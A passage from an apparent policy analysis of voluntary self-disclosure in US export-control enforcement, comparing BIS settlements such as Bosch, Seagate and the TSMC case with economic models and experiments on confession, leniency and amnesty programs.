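Bosch and Applied Materials both relied on a mistaken reading of the rules and sold to Chinese companies on the Entity List. Bosch disclosed and its penalty was 50 percent of the value of the sales, while Applied Materials received no credit for disclosure and paid 200 percent. This difference does not show that disclosing cut Bosch's penalty by three quarters.

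Bosch's 50 percent matches BIS's ceiling for a disclosed, non-egregious case, and Applied Materials' 200 percent matches the ceiling for an undisclosed, egregious one. If BIS classed the cases that way, disclosure halves the ceiling and a non-egregious finding halves it again, so Applied Materials would have faced a ceiling of about $126 million instead of $252 million if it had disclosed. The real effect of disclosure could be larger, because BIS may also be less likely to judge a case egregious when the company comes forward, but outsiders can't measure that from the published orders.

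The Seagate case makes the comparison harder still. Seagate broke the same Huawei rule as Bosch, on a far larger scale and after its competitors had stopped, and it received no credit for disclosing. Yet its penalty was 27 percent of the transaction value, while Bosch's was 50 percent. Bosch did no better relative to profit either. Its penalty was more than three times its pre-tax profit on the sales, while Seagate's was more than twice its estimated net profit.

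The most likely reason is that BIS changed its penalty guidelines between the two settlements. In a non-egregious case, the old cap of $250,000 per violation would have limited Seagate's base penalty for its 429 violations to about $107 million, so BIS probably treated the case as egregious or departed far from the schedule. The size of the sales may also have mattered, since half of their value would have been $552 million. Comparing settlements from before and after 2024 therefore mixes the effect of disclosure with the effects of the new rules and the limits of what BIS could negotiate.

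The smallest case in the table supports the same conclusion. KPMG's *U.S. BIS reaches settlement with manufacturer for export control violations* (2026) describes a California manufacturer that sold $400,088 of brushes to two Chinese companies on the Entity List. It had no formal compliance program and stopped only after BIS told it about the license requirement. Its $1.7 million penalty was more than four times the value of the sales, the highest ratio in the table. But BIS suspended the whole penalty for a year and will waive it if the company trains its staff, audits its controls and commits no further violations. The manufacturer may therefore pay nothing even though it did not come forward, while Exyte paid $1.5 million after doing so.

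A fair test of disclosure's effect would compare two cases with similar goods, buyers and knowledge, settled by BIS under the same guidelines, where only one company had disclosed. The published cases contain no such pair. They do support the narrower conclusion that, since the 2024 changes, no self-disclosed case in the table with a known ratio has brought a penalty much above half the transaction value, while both large undisclosed cases brought penalties of at least twice that value.

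The orders are even less informative about late confessions. To tell a late confession from an honest correction, a reader needs to know when the company learned of the violation and when it reported it. BIS gave both dates, at least approximately, for Integra and for Teledyne's Hong Kong shipments. It published only the disclosure dates for GlobalFoundries and neither date for Exyte or Bosch.

### When an outsider finds the problem: TSMC

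The Taiwanese company TSMC makes chips that other companies design. It stopped supplying Huawei in September 2020 because of US restrictions. In October 2024, the Canadian research firm TechInsights took apart a Huawei Ascend 910B, then the company's most advanced AI processor, and found a chip that TSMC had made. TechInsights told TSMC before publishing its findings, and TSMC notified the US Commerce Department, according to the Taipei Times (2024).

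Li's *TSMC flags potential Huawei chip violation to US, raising export control concerns* also describes the TechInsights discovery, but adds that TSMC, acting on its own suspicions, had promptly reported an order for something resembling the Huawei processor. The two accounts may describe different contacts with the department. If TSMC reported the order before TechInsights called, its claim to have acted voluntarily is much stronger.

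If TechInsights came first, TSMC could still meet BIS's timing test, because TechInsights is a private company and only the US government's knowledge counts. OFAC's test would probably give the same result in a comparable sanctions case. But TSMC might fail the Justice Department's test, because TechInsights was preparing to publish, which made exposure imminent.

There is no public evidence that TSMC knew of the problem before TechInsights called. But when the news will come out anyway, a company has every reason to report at once whether or not it already knew, so a prompt report is weak evidence of honesty.

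It is also unclear whether TSMC made a voluntary self-disclosure in the legal sense. A company can tell the government that its chip has reportedly turned up in a forbidden product without admitting that it broke any rule. It can also report a suspicious customer, which is a tip about someone else. To earn disclosure credit, TSMC would have had to describe its own suspected violations and follow up with a full account.

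The investigation soon centered on Sophgo, a Chinese company for which TSMC had made a chip matching the one in the Huawei processor. TSMC suspended shipments to Sophgo. In November 2024 the Commerce Department ordered TSMC to stop sending China advanced chips that could be used for AI (Reuters, in Claims Journal, 2025). By April 2025, Reuters reported that TSMC could face a penalty of $1 billion or more. Cao (2025) noted that it was unclear how or when the matter would end.

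A billion-dollar penalty would require $500 million in transactions if BIS charged the maximum of twice their value. If BIS charged half their value, which is roughly what Exyte and Bosch paid, it would require $2 billion in transactions.

The matter appears to be unresolved. A settlement of that size would have been the largest in BIS's history and moved Applied Materials' $252 million penalty to third, but Miller & Chevalier's *BIS Export Controls 2025 Year-in-Review and 2026 Mid-Year Update* still ranks that penalty second. When the case ends, BIS's explanation of the penalty may show whether it gives disclosure credit to a company that reported after an outsider had found the evidence.

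### AI-chip smuggling

None of the settlements in the table concerns finished AI processors. The government has pursued the smuggling of those chips mainly through criminal cases. In his February 2026 testimony, Peters cited recent indictments and arrests in southern Texas and central Florida of people and companies accused of smuggling advanced AI chips or exporting them without a license. He attributed them to BIS's work with the Justice Department. He did not explain how the investigations began or mention a self-report by any defendant.

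Many smugglers are unlikely to report themselves. The Justice Department promises declinations to companies, not to individuals, and to qualify, a business that exists to smuggle chips would have to give up its profits and name its own managers. Legitimate sellers and server makers whose chips ended up with smugglers are more likely to disclose. Such a company might discover that a customer had lied about where a shipment was going. Its report would be a tip if it had broken no rule itself, but it could make a voluntary self-disclosure if it had exported the chips without a required license, even unknowingly.

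The existing cases therefore show how BIS treats companies that disclose sales of wafers, sensors and factory equipment, but they provide no direct evidence that reduced penalties help uncover diverted AI chips.

### The disclosures that never become public

Companies that disclose their own violations are rarely fined. Troutman Pepper Locke notes that, by BIS's account, nearly all past disclosures ended with a warning letter or no action. The firm counts GlobalFoundries, Integra and Exyte among a small group of exceptions, mostly in areas of high national-security concern. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Illegal Exports to Russia Get $1.6 Million Penalty* describes another exception, in which an American company disclosed that it had sold machine parts to a foreign firm that sent them on to Russia.

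The average discloser thus fares much better than the table suggests. BIS publishes a settlement when it imposes a penalty, so companies that received only a letter do not appear in the table. A company with a minor filing error would learn little from Exyte's 53 percent. The "nearly all" figure may be of little use to a company that has sold goods to SMIC, because most of the disclosures behind it probably concerned less serious matters.

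The antiboycott rules provide an extreme example of how public cases can mislead. These rules restrict American companies from joining foreign boycotts that the United States does not support, and require them to report requests to do so. Miller & Chevalier counted one published settlement in 2025 and three in the first half of 2026, and all four involved self-disclosure. BIS probably learns of few violations any other way, because outsiders seldom see how a company answered a customer's boycott request. That explanation is likelier than the one the four cases alone might suggest, which is that BIS punishes only companies that confess.

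Companies that found a violation and never reported it are the most important group, and they appear in no public record. Suppose that 1,000 companies discover serious violations in a year and 600 of them report. BIS fines ten of those. It has few agents, so it also catches and fines only ten of the 400 that stayed silent. The next year, BIS treats disclosers more harshly, and only 300 out of 1,000 report. If BIS again fines ten companies from each group, its published settlements will look the same, but the number of hidden violations will rise from 390 to 690.

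Annual totals of disclosures would reveal the fall from 600 to 300, but they are hard to interpret. Filings can fall because companies are complying better, and they can rise because new rules have created new ways to make mistakes. Integra's violations, for example, became possible only when BIS added the company's transistors to the Russia controls. Quarterly reports of minor violations can also lower BIS's count of filings while companies disclose just as much. To learn whether leniency works, one would have to know how many violations companies discover, and companies that don't disclose theirs have no reason to reveal that number.

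This gap in the evidence makes it hard to settle an argument between BIS and the lawyers who advise exporters. After the Exyte settlement, Troutman Pepper Locke warned that if the government penalized disclosers more aggressively, companies "may be more inclined to resolve these issues internally". The worry predates that settlement. When BIS made it riskier in 2023 to stay silent about significant violations, Paul, Weiss' *BIS Imposes $300 Million Penalty Against Seagate for Export Control Violations* (2023) called the agency's changes to the disclosure program "controversial".

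BIS officials have answered that disclosers do benefit. When the bureau settled with GlobalFoundries, John Sonderman, then director of its enforcement office, called the reduced penalty "the main incentive of our VSD policies". BIS has also said it prefers remedies other than fines for lower-value violations with few aggravating factors. It can also point to the added penalty for deliberately not disclosing.

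That answer is convincing for a company that expects BIS to catch it. Exyte paid much less than the maximum, and Cadence's case shows how badly a company can fare when a subpoena arrives before it discloses. The answer is weaker for a company that expects to go unnoticed. By disclosing, Exyte ended up paying $1.5 million, plus lawyers' fees, for a violation that BIS might never have noticed. Other companies with Chinese subsidiaries and similar suppliers can read the same order, and BIS has no way of counting those that decide not to disclose.

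## What economic models predict about confession and deterrence

The public record leaves out firms that found a violation and kept quiet. Economists have instead modeled what would make such a firm report, assuming that it compares the cost of reporting with the expected cost of silence and chooses the lower. The standard model is in Kaplow and Shavell's *Optimal Law Enforcement with Self-Reporting of Behavior* (1994). Malik independently published a similar analysis of pollution control in *Self-Reporting and the Design of Policies for Regulating Stochastic Pollution* (1993). Both found that self-reporting can achieve the same level of compliance at a lower enforcement cost.

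### When reporting is cheaper than silence

Let p be the probability that the authority finds the violation on its own, f the penalty if it does, and r the penalty if the firm reports first. A firm that stays silent pays pf on average, while a firm that reports pays r for certain. The firm therefore reports when r is less than pf.

Suppose an authority oversees 1,000 exporters. Each year it examines one in five, at $50,000 per examination, and fines each violator it finds $10 million. The expected fine for a violation is therefore $2 million. One hundred exporters stand to gain more than that, so they break the rules. The authority spends $10 million on 200 examinations and finds about 20 of the violators.

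Now the authority offers a penalty of $1.99 million to any exporter that reports itself. All 100 violators accept, because they would otherwise expect to pay $2 million. The authority still examines one in five of the other 900 exporters, which takes 180 examinations and costs $9 million. It saves $1 million and learns of every violation. Deterrence is almost unchanged, because breaking the rules costs only $10,000 less than before.

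A much larger discount would also bring in all 100 reports, but it would weaken deterrence. If the reporting penalty were $1 million, an exporter that could gain $1.5 million from a violation would commit it and then confess. The model therefore sets r just below pf.

The authority has to continue the examinations even though, in the model, everyone who still faces one is innocent. If it stopped them, p would fall to zero and no firm would pay anything to confess.

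Reports also cost money to process. Kaplow and Shavell note that an authority must collect a penalty from every firm that reports, including the many it would never have caught. In the example, the authority saves an average of $10,000 per confessed violator by not having to examine them. But it must also process the 80 percent of cases it would otherwise have missed, so the saving disappears if each case costs more than $12,500 to process. This is a good reason to handle minor violations with short reports.

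A firm might confess to a minor violation to draw attention away from a serious one. In a version of the model with several kinds of violation, Kaplow and Shavell find that the authority should examine firms that report nothing most often, those that report minor violations less often, and those that report the worst kind never. Suppose the maximum penalty is $20 million, and the penalty for a reported violation is $5 million for the worst kind and $1 million for a minor one. The examination rates are then 25 percent for firms that report nothing and 21 percent for those that report the minor violation. A firm guilty of the worst violation that admits only the minor one pays $1 million and has a 21 percent chance of paying another $19 million. On average it pays about $5 million, the same as if it had reported the worst violation. By this reasoning, BIS's fast track for minor violations is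 safe only if the bureau still checks a fair number of the firms that use it.

### What a 50 percent discount can achieve

If reporting halves the penalty (r = f/2), the firm reports only if p, the chance of discovery, exceeds one half. On penalties alone, a firm that sees a 30 percent chance of discovery would stay silent. The size of the fine makes no difference, because doubling it doubles both the reduced penalty for reporting and the expected penalty for staying silent.

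The official discounts are not always exactly half, so the threshold varies:

| Situation | Penalty if the firm reports | Penalty if the agency finds it | Reporting pays if p exceeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| BIS, $10 million shipment, non-egregious, at the ceilings | $5 million | $10 million | 50% |
| Same shipment, if disclosure also averts an egregious finding | $5 million | $20 million | 25% |
| OFAC, $5,000 transaction, non-egregious | $2,500 | $10,000 | 25% |
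| OFAC, $1,000 transaction, non-egregious | $500 | $10,000 | 5% |
| OFAC, $10 million transaction, non-egregious, 40% credit for cooperating after discovery | $188,850 | $226,620 | 83% |

OFAC's cooperation credit can badly weaken the incentive to disclose, as the 83 percent in the last row shows. That figure would be lower if the discloser also received credit for cooperating.

Arlen (2012), in *The Failure of the Organizational Sentencing Guidelines*, found the same weakness in the federal sentencing rules for companies. If the government has a 20 percent chance of punishing a silent firm and is certain to punish one that confesses, a firm gains by confessing only if the reduced fine is less than one fifth of the full one. But reporting, cooperating and accepting responsibility could at most halve the fine for a company with at least 5,000 employees whose senior managers took part in the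 crime. Since cooperation after discovery would have earned some of that reduction anyway, Arlen puts the reduction for reporting itself at no more than 30 percent. A firm with a lower culpability score could cut its fine by as much as 95 percent. The rules gave the weakest incentive to report to the companies whose crimes are hardest to detect. Their fine provisions don't apply to most export-control violations, but a company deciding whether to disclose one faces the same calculation.

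Nobody has a good estimate of p for export violations. Arlen thinks the government detects far less than a third of financial crimes. If export enforcement does no better, a 50 percent discount can't by itself explain why firms disclose. Firms that disclose must fear something besides the fine, think discovery is more likely than it is, or want to obey the law.

### Making silence more expensive

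An agency can lower the detection probability at which reporting becomes worthwhile, without offering a larger discount, by punishing deliberate silence more heavily. Suppose a firm that reports pays $5 million and one that BIS catches normally pays $10 million. If a firm that knew of its violation and said nothing pays $15 million when caught, reporting becomes worthwhile at a detection probability of one third. If that penalty rises to $20 million, the threshold falls to one quarter.

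The increase from $10 million to $20 million for deliberate silence would apply only when BIS could prove that the firm knew. If BIS could prove this in only half of the cases it discovered, the average penalty would rise to only $15 million, and the threshold would be one third.

In the basic model, the penalty for silence should be as high as possible, because every violator then reports and nobody pays it. But a firm cannot pay more than it has. If a small distributor with $3 million in assets would owe $2 million after reporting and $4 million if caught, it can lose only $3 million by staying silent. Reporting is then cheaper on average only if p, the probability of being caught, exceeds two thirds. Shell companies set up for a few shipments have even fewer assets to lose.

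### The gain from the violation

A firm deciding whether to break the rules also considers its gain from doing so, g. It expects g minus r if it plans to confess and g minus pf if it plans to stay silent, so the violation is profitable whenever g exceeds the smaller of r and pf. Letting the firm keep its gain whether or not it confesses therefore makes violations more attractive but doesn't affect its later choice between confessing and staying silent.

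Under a safe harbor, r is zero, so any gain makes a planned violation worthwhile if the firm can confess before the authority finds out.

For a clerical error, g is close to zero. Typing 100 instead of 110 makes the company no money, so nobody will do it deliberately to take advantage of the safe harbor. Forgiving the error barely weakens deterrence and gives the authority a correct record. Careless record-keeping can save money, though. A company that does without a $90,000-a-year compliance clerk gains a little from every error the clerk would have caught. Arlen and Kraakman (1997) argue more generally in *Controlling Corporate Misconduct* that a firm will take the right precautions only if it bears the cost of the harm it causes. A safe harbor for clerical errors should therefore exclude a firm that keeps making the same error.

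The existing discounts do fairly well on this test when officials classify the case correctly. At BIS's ceiling for a disclosed, non-egregious violation, a planned sale pays only if the profit is more than half the price, and few hardware sales are that profitable. OFAC's cap is much weaker. On a $10 million sale with a 20 percent margin, a firm that paid the $188,850 base penalty would keep about $1.8 million. A deliberate sale of that size should count as egregious and carry a $10 million base penalty even after disclosure, but only if OFAC can tell that it was deliberate.

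### Waiting for the inspection

In Kaplow and Shavell's model, a violator decides once whether to report, but a real firm can put off the decision month after month while its probability of detection changes.

A hypothetical data-center operator begins renting servers to a new customer on January 1 for a profit of $100,000 a month. That day, its managers learn that the rules forbid serving this customer. The penalty is $4 million if the authority finds the violation and $2 million if the operator reports it. In an ordinary month, the chance of discovery is 1 percent. Inspectors announce their visits two weeks ahead, and an inspection has an 80 percent chance of uncovering the violation.

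If the managers report immediately, the operator pays $2 million. If they wait a month, it earns $100,000 and takes a 1 percent chance of paying an extra $2 million, an average cost of $20,000. Waiting therefore leaves it $80,000 better off, and the same is true in February and every month after that. On December 31, the managers receive a letter announcing an inspection. Staying silent would now cost $3.2 million on average, so they report that week. The operator has earned $1.2 million since January, and the authority had only about an 11 percent chance of finding out during the year.

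Another operator in the same position might discover its mistake on December 31 and report it the next day. It would also pay $2 million, because a flat discount is the same for an honest correction as for a late confession.

The $2 million penalty stops the operator from planning all this in advance because it exceeds the year's profit. Under a safe harbor with no penalty for reporting, the managers would come out roughly $670,000 ahead by breaking the rule on purpose. They could expect about $1.1 million in rental profit, allowing for the chance that discovery cuts it short, against an expected penalty of about $450,000 for being found out before the letter arrived.

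### Three ways to discourage waiting

An authority could increase the reporting penalty the longer the operator waits, refuse credit for reports made after its first official query, or make the operator surrender its profit. The table shows the operator's profit minus its penalty under each rule, assuming nobody discovers the violation before the letter arrives and the letter counts as an official query.

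| Rule | Report on January 1 | Wait for the letter |
|---|---|---|
| Flat 50% discount | –$2 million | –$0.8 million |
| Reporting penalty rises by $100,000 a month | –$2 million | –$2 million |
| No credit after the letter | –$2 million | –$2 million on average, by staying silent |
| Profit surrendered as well as the $2 million penalty | –$2 million | –$2 million |

Under all three alternatives, an operator gains nothing by waiting, even if it goes undiscovered for twelve months, and the risk of earlier discovery makes waiting a losing choice. But each alternative has its own weakness.

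Kaplow and Shavell support something close to a penalty reduction that shrinks with delay. They argue that the reduction for confessing should match the chance that the offender would have escaped, so it should be smaller when the police have more evidence. With an 80 percent chance of detection after the letter, the right reduction would be 20 percent, for a penalty of $3.2 million. The rising penalty reaches that amount after twelve months. An operator that has waited longer would do better to stay silent, so the penalty must stop rising at some point if the rule is to bring in late confessions.

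It also needs a starting date. If time is counted from when the firm discovers the violation, the managers can lie about when they discovered it. If time is counted from the violation itself, the operator that found its mistake on December 31 pays $3.2 million despite reporting it within a day.

**A cutoff at the first official query** needs no evidence of what the managers knew, but it works only if they can't predict the query. If they know that inspectors always write on December 31, they will wait until December 30 to confess. If the query could come at any time, an operator that waits too long loses $1.2 million, the difference between $3.2 million and $2 million. It gains $80,000 for each month it waits, so it will report immediately only if the chance of a query exceeds about 7 percent a month, or roughly one query every 15 months on average. The cutoff also denies credit to a firm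 that first learns of its mistake from the query.

**Surrender of the gain.** If the operator must hand over its rental profit when it confesses, waiting another month earns it nothing and still risks discovery. *Battle for our Souls* (2023), a law-review article on deterring corporate misconduct, similarly argues that corporate liability should remove the expected profit from misconduct and lead firms to detect and report it.

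These aims partly conflict, because handing over profits makes reporting more expensive. Suppose a safe harbor carries no penalty but requires the operator to give up its $1.2 million profit. If the authority finds the violation first, the operator loses the $1.2 million and also pays a $4 million penalty. Reporting then pays only if p exceeds 23 percent, whereas it would pay at any positive p if the operator could keep the profit.

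Requiring operators only to surrender their gains is also too lenient, because an operator that confesses breaks even and one that inspectors never visit keeps everything. If half of the operators that break the rule never receive a letter, breaking it for a year earns $600,000 on average, ignoring the small risk of discovery in ordinary months. To make this unprofitable, the authority would have to add a penalty of at least $1.2 million for operators that confess.

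Surrender still looks like the best of the three for gains an accountant can measure, since it doesn't depend on when the managers learned of the violation or on surprising them. It works less well for other gains, such as a customer relationship secured by a forbidden sale, which a supplier cannot easily surrender.

### Repairing the harm

Confession can also reduce the harm a violation causes. Innes (1999), in *Remediation and self-reporting in optimal law enforcement*, studied environmental violations and noted that firms that report can clean up every time, while silent firms clean up only if the authority catches them. If a cleanup prevents $1 million of harm and the chance of detection, p, is 20 percent, cleanup prevents an average of $200,000 of harm when firms stay silent and $1 million when they report. The authority therefore has reason to offer a larger discount where prompt repair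 matters.

However, the firm also has to pay for the repair. If recovering diverted servers costs $1 million whether the firm reports or BIS catches it, then on the $10 million shipment the firm chooses between paying $6 million for certain and a chance of paying $11 million. The threshold rises from 50 to 55 percent.

Innes's argument applies only while there is still something to repair. This is another reason to make penalty relief depend on how quickly a party discloses, even when the delay was innocent.

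### Why a firm might prefer not to look

The basic model assumes that the company knows about its violation. But companies often have to search for misconduct by their employees, and liability can discourage them from searching. Jennifer Arlen, a law professor, named this problem in *The Potentially Perverse Effects of Corporate Criminal Liability* (1994). Monitoring lowers a company's expected fines by deterring some employees, but raises them by exposing violations by those it doesn't deter.

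In an example from Arlen and Kraakman, five employees break the law if the company doesn't monitor them, and the government detects each violation with a probability of one fifth, so the company expects to pay one fine. With monitoring, only three employees break the law, but the probability of detection rises to one half, so the company expects to pay one and a half fines plus the cost of monitoring. The company therefore does better not to monitor, and a larger fine strengthens that incentive.

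A discount can change the result. If the company pays half the normal fine for each violation detected under its monitoring program, its expected fines fall to three quarters of a full fine. Monitoring then saves money if it costs less than a quarter of a fine. The extra penalty for deliberate silence, however, discourages monitoring by a company that doubts it would report what it found.

Arlen and Kraakman propose high penalties with large reductions for companies that monitor, investigate and report. Even a company that did all three would owe the harm divided by the probability of detection, or $2 million for a $1 million harm with a 50% chance of detection, because otherwise it would have too little reason to prevent violations. According to Corporate Crime Reporter's *NYU Law Professor Jennifer Arlen on Corporate Crime and Prosecutorial Discretion*, Arlen later summarized the proposal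 as civil penalties but no criminal liability for such a company. Bosch's case roughly followed this pattern, with a declination and a BIS penalty.

The proposal assumes that officials can recognize a good monitoring program. If they set the standard too low, companies will monitor too little, and if the standard is unclear, companies cannot count on the reduced penalty.

### Where the assumptions fail

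**Firms face different detection probabilities, and most can only guess theirs.** Suppose one exporter has a 60 percent chance of discovery because agents already watch its distributor, and another has a 10 percent chance. If the penalty is $5 million for reporting and $10 million for being caught, only the first reports. To attract the second, the authority would have to charge less than $1 million, but then the first could also break the rules and confess for less than $1 million. A single discount therefore tends to draw reports of the violations the authority was most likely to find anyway. Kaplow and Shavell acknowledge that some violators stay silent because they know detection is unlikely, while others underestimate the risk or don't realize they have broken a rule.

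**The penalty for reporting is uncertain too.** In the model, a firm that dislikes risk may pay slightly more than pf in exchange for a known penalty, but BIS does not set the penalty in advance. GlobalFoundries paid about 3 percent of its transaction value and Integra 49 percent. For a $10 million shipment with a $10 million penalty for being caught, those shares would put the threshold, the chance of being caught above which reporting is worthwhile, anywhere from 3 to 49 percent. A cautious firm may plan for the higher figure and stay silent, even if BIS would have imposed a small penalty.

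**Some costs of confessing get no discount.** Suppose publicity would cost a company $3 million in lost business whether it reported the violation or BIS caught it. Reporting would then cost $8 million for certain and getting caught would cost $13 million, so reporting would be cheaper on average only if the chance of getting caught were above 62 percent. Legal fees have a similar effect, since a company that stays silent and escapes detection never pays for a five-year review.

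The possible loss of export privileges can have the opposite effect. If a denial order would cost the company $50 million and BIS would impose one on a fifth of the firms it catches, being caught costs $20 million on average instead of $10 million. Reporting, at $5 million, is then cheaper on average if the chance of being caught is above 25 percent. This assumes that disclosure removes the risk of a denial order. If one in 20 companies that disclosed still received an order, the threshold would be 37.5 percent.

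**The people who decide may not share the firm's interests.** Arlen and Kraakman assume for most of their analysis that a company tries to maximize profits, but they recognize that managers bear much of the burden of policing and don't directly pay the company's fines. A sales director who approved a forbidden shipment might lose a job or go to prison if the company confesses. If it stays silent, the director may have retired or moved to a competitor by the time anyone finds out. A discount large enough to persuade the shareholders may therefore not persuade the director, who may be the only person in the company who knows about the shipment.

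## What experiments and studies of similar programs found

The models assume that a firm weighs what it would lose by confessing against what it expects to lose by staying silent. Researchers have tested this in laboratories by paying volunteers to play firms and changing one penalty at a time. They have also studied official records, comparing the years before and after a program began, or those who disclosed with those who did not. No known study of either kind covers disclosures to BIS or OFAC. The evidence comes from studies of pollution, price-fixing and unpaid taxes, and some of it applies poorly to exporters.

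### Changing the price of a confession

Murphy and Stranlund (2005), in *An Investigation of Voluntary Discovery and Disclosure of Environmental Violations*, tested the standard model on 180 students at the University of Massachusetts. Each student chose the probability of an accident and earned more for choosing a higher one. The student then faced a 60 percent chance of an audit and a $2.50 fine if the audit uncovered an accident, so hiding an accident cost $1.50 on average.

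Every student played this game under seven sets of rules. Six of the seven let the student promise to disclose any accident in return for a smaller, certain penalty. In three of those six, students could disclose only if they first paid 20 cents to learn whether an accident had occurred, much as a firm pays for an internal audit.

| Penalty for disclosing | Cost of finding out | Students who chose to disclose | Expected accidents | Expected audits | Expected fines |
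|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No disclosure option | None | None | 92 | 108 | 55 |
| $2.35 | None | 38 | 83 | 96 | 58 |
| $1.50 | None | 79 | 91 | 82 | 72 |
| $0.97 | None | 117 | 112 | 61 | 98 |
| $1.50 | $0.20 | 66 | 86 | 86 | 67 |
| $0.97 | $0.20 | 94 | 99 | 73 | 83 |
| $0.60 | $0.20 | 134 | 119 | 51 | 109 |

The audit rate and the full fine never changed, so any difference between the rows comes from the disclosure option. When the reduced fine was $1.50, equal to the average cost of not disclosing, 79 students chose to disclose, and the expected number of accidents was about the same as without the option. The authority also needed about a quarter fewer audits. These results match what Kaplow and Shavell predicted.

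Cutting the penalty to $0.97 led 38 more students to disclose but raised expected accidents from 91 to 112. The students who planned to disclose had become less careful, accepting a 69 percent chance of an accident, compared with 50 percent among those who planned to stay silent. A discount of half would have set the penalty at $1.25, somewhere between these two results.

The 20-cent charge, though small, cut the number of disclosers from 117 to 94 when the penalty was $0.97. The authority could reverse that drop by lowering the penalty to $0.60, but accidents then rose to 119. An exporter facing a five-year review of its shipping records must consider a much larger cost before it knows whether it has anything to disclose.

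The students did not all switch at the point where disclosure became cheaper on average. At $2.35, 38 students disclosed even though it cost more on average than staying silent, and at $0.97, 63 stayed silent even though disclosing cost less. Murphy and Stranlund suspected that the students differed in how much they disliked risk, but did not measure this. Similar differences among companies would help explain why some disclose to BIS even when the odds of discovery seem too low to make a 50 percent discount worthwhile.

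The experiment did not test late confessions, because students had to commit before they knew whether an accident had happened and so could not wait for a sign that an auditor was coming. They also knew the exact chance of an audit, 60 percent, which is probably far higher than most exporters face. Each student decided alone and paid the fine personally, unlike a sales director whose employer pays.

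### Confessing when nobody is looking

In the models, a firm with no fear of discovery would have no reason to confess if confessing carried any penalty. Peer, Acquisti and Shalvi (2014), in *I cheated, but only a little*, studied people who had no such fear and could confess without penalty.

PsyPost's *Partial confessions are attractive, but come with an emotional cost* (2014) describes the largest of several experiments on partial confessions. Online, 2,113 people predicted ten coin tosses and earned 10 cents for each correct guess they reported. They did not know that the researchers could see the actual results. About 35 percent cheated, typically by claiming three extra correct guesses. The researchers then invited everyone to confess and promised to pay them according to their original report, whatever they said.

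Of about 740 cheaters, only 19 percent (roughly 140) confessed, and 40 percent of those (about 56) admitted just part of what they had done. Some people evidently confess out of guilt, without any threat. But four out of five cheaters kept quiet even though they would have lost nothing by confessing, which suggests that a safe harbor without inspections would miss most deliberate violations.

Partial confessions were more common among people who had cheated as much as they could. This is worrying for disclosure programs, since a company with a large violation could likewise admit only a small part of it. In another experiment, people read about a man who had rolled a one on a die and claimed a six. They found him more believable if he later admitted to the one than if he changed his claim to a five, but they believed the five more than the original six. A partial confession can gain some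 trust, although partial confessors in the coin-tossing game felt worse than those who confessed fully or not at all.

The manager who signs a company's disclosure may feel guilt, even though the company itself doesn't. The experiments are more useful as a warning to the official reading the disclosure that it may be incomplete. OFAC refuses to give credit for "materially incomplete" disclosures, but this addresses the problem only if someone checks what a firm left out.

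### When a partner can confess first

A person who breaks the law alone can wait to see whether an inspector comes, but a member of a cartel (a group of competitors that secretly agree on prices) also has to worry that another member will report first. Most rich countries now offer leniency to cartel members who report, and they often give the first the best terms.

*Fines, Leniency and Rewards in Antitrust* (Bigoni, Fridolfsson and colleagues, 2008) reports an experiment on such policies with 390 people in Stockholm and Rome. Pairs of players sold competing products and chose a price from 0 to 12 in each period. If both charged 3, the competitive price, each earned 100 points. If both charged 9, each earned 180. If they agreed on 9 and one secretly charged 7, that player earned 296 and the partner earned 20.

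Players who discussed prices counted as a cartel. In the versions with a competition law, the authority had a 10 percent chance each period of finding the cartel and fining each member 200 points. Either player could also report the cartel, and could do so before the partner saw that period's prices.

A player who undercut the partner and reported the cartel earned 296 points. Without leniency, a 200-point fine reduced this to 96. With leniency, the reporter kept all 296, while the partner earned 20 and paid the fine. In another version, the reporter also received the partner's fine as a reward.

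| | No cartel law | Fines only | Fines and leniency | Fines and rewards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pairs in a cartel, average period | 96% | 58% | 26% | 23% |
| Reporting rate when a cartel existed | None possible | 9% | 51% | 94% |
| Average price | 4.9 | 5.3 | 4.8 | 4.0 |
| Average price in cartels | 5.0 | 6.1 | 7.0 | 5.3 |

The fine and the chance of detection were the same in all three versions with a law, so neither can explain the fall from 58 to 26 percent. Leniency deterred cartels by increasing the risk that a partner would report them. With leniency, 70 percent of players who undercut an agreed price also reported the cartel before their partner could find out, compared with almost none without it. Pairs whose cartel ended this way rarely formed another.

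Average prices, however, were no lower with leniency than with no cartel law at all, because the cartels that survived charged more. Bigoni and colleagues think players stuck to their agreements partly because a betrayal led to a long price war. Leniency worked very well when judged by confessions or the number of cartels, but customers paid about the same. For export controls, the equivalent of the price is the number of chips held by people barred from having them, which neither disclosures nor settlements measure.

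Rewards did bring prices down. In the version with rewards, players reported 118 of their 120 cartels during the first period, usually because a member had joined only to collect the reward.

Small changes in the rules of these games can alter the results. Bigoni and colleagues compare their experiment with an earlier one by Hinloopen and Soetevent, in which players could report only after prices became public and leniency lowered the prices that cartels charged. The deterrent effect is more consistent, since it also appeared in that experiment and in another by Apesteguia, Dufwenberg and Selten.

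### Amnesties in the laboratory

Governments often announce a tax amnesty and tougher enforcement together, which makes it hard to tell which one caused any later improvement in compliance. Alm, McKee and Beck (1990), in *Amazing Grace*, separated the two effects in an experiment and found that compliance was higher after an amnesty combined with stricter enforcement than after stricter enforcement alone.

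One reason could be that honest reporting now may expose earlier dishonest reporting, so forgiving past violations makes it safer to start obeying the rules. A taxpayer who starts declaring income from a foreign account invites questions about earlier years. An exporter has the same problem if it corrects a product's classification this year, because the new code shows that last year's shipments needed a license.

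How an amnesty is adopted may also affect compliance. *Tax Amnesty and Political Participation* (2004) reports experiments in Costa Rica and Switzerland in which compliance rose only when participants had voted on the amnesty after discussing it. That result may apply less to companies than to citizens, since companies don't vote on BIS's rules.

A single amnesty also differs from a permanent program. Ross and Buckwalter, in *Strategic Tax Planning for State Tax Amnesties*, examine the risk that taxpayers who know an amnesty is coming will deliberately fall behind on their taxes to use it. Governments can limit this by making recent tax periods ineligible. BIS and OFAC don't exclude recent violations, so a firm deciding whether to break the rules can always count on their discount.

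### What companies told the EPA

Among the programs that researchers have studied with real data, the Audit Policy of the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) most resembles BIS's. Since 1995, the EPA has reduced penalties for companies that disclose and correct their own violations. *Big Field, Small Potatoes* (Pfaff and Sanchirico, 2004) compared the violations companies disclosed under the policy with those the EPA found itself.

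The EPA's policy divides a fine into two parts. One part takes back the money a company gained by breaking the rule, and the company always owes it. The other, called the "gravity" component, punishes the violation. The EPA waives the entire gravity component if the company found the violation through systematic auditing, disclosed it within 21 days of discovery and corrected it within 60 days. If the company found it some other way but met the remaining conditions, the EPA reduces the gravity component by 75 percent. Violations that are part of a repeated pattern, or that may cause serious harm, do not qualify.

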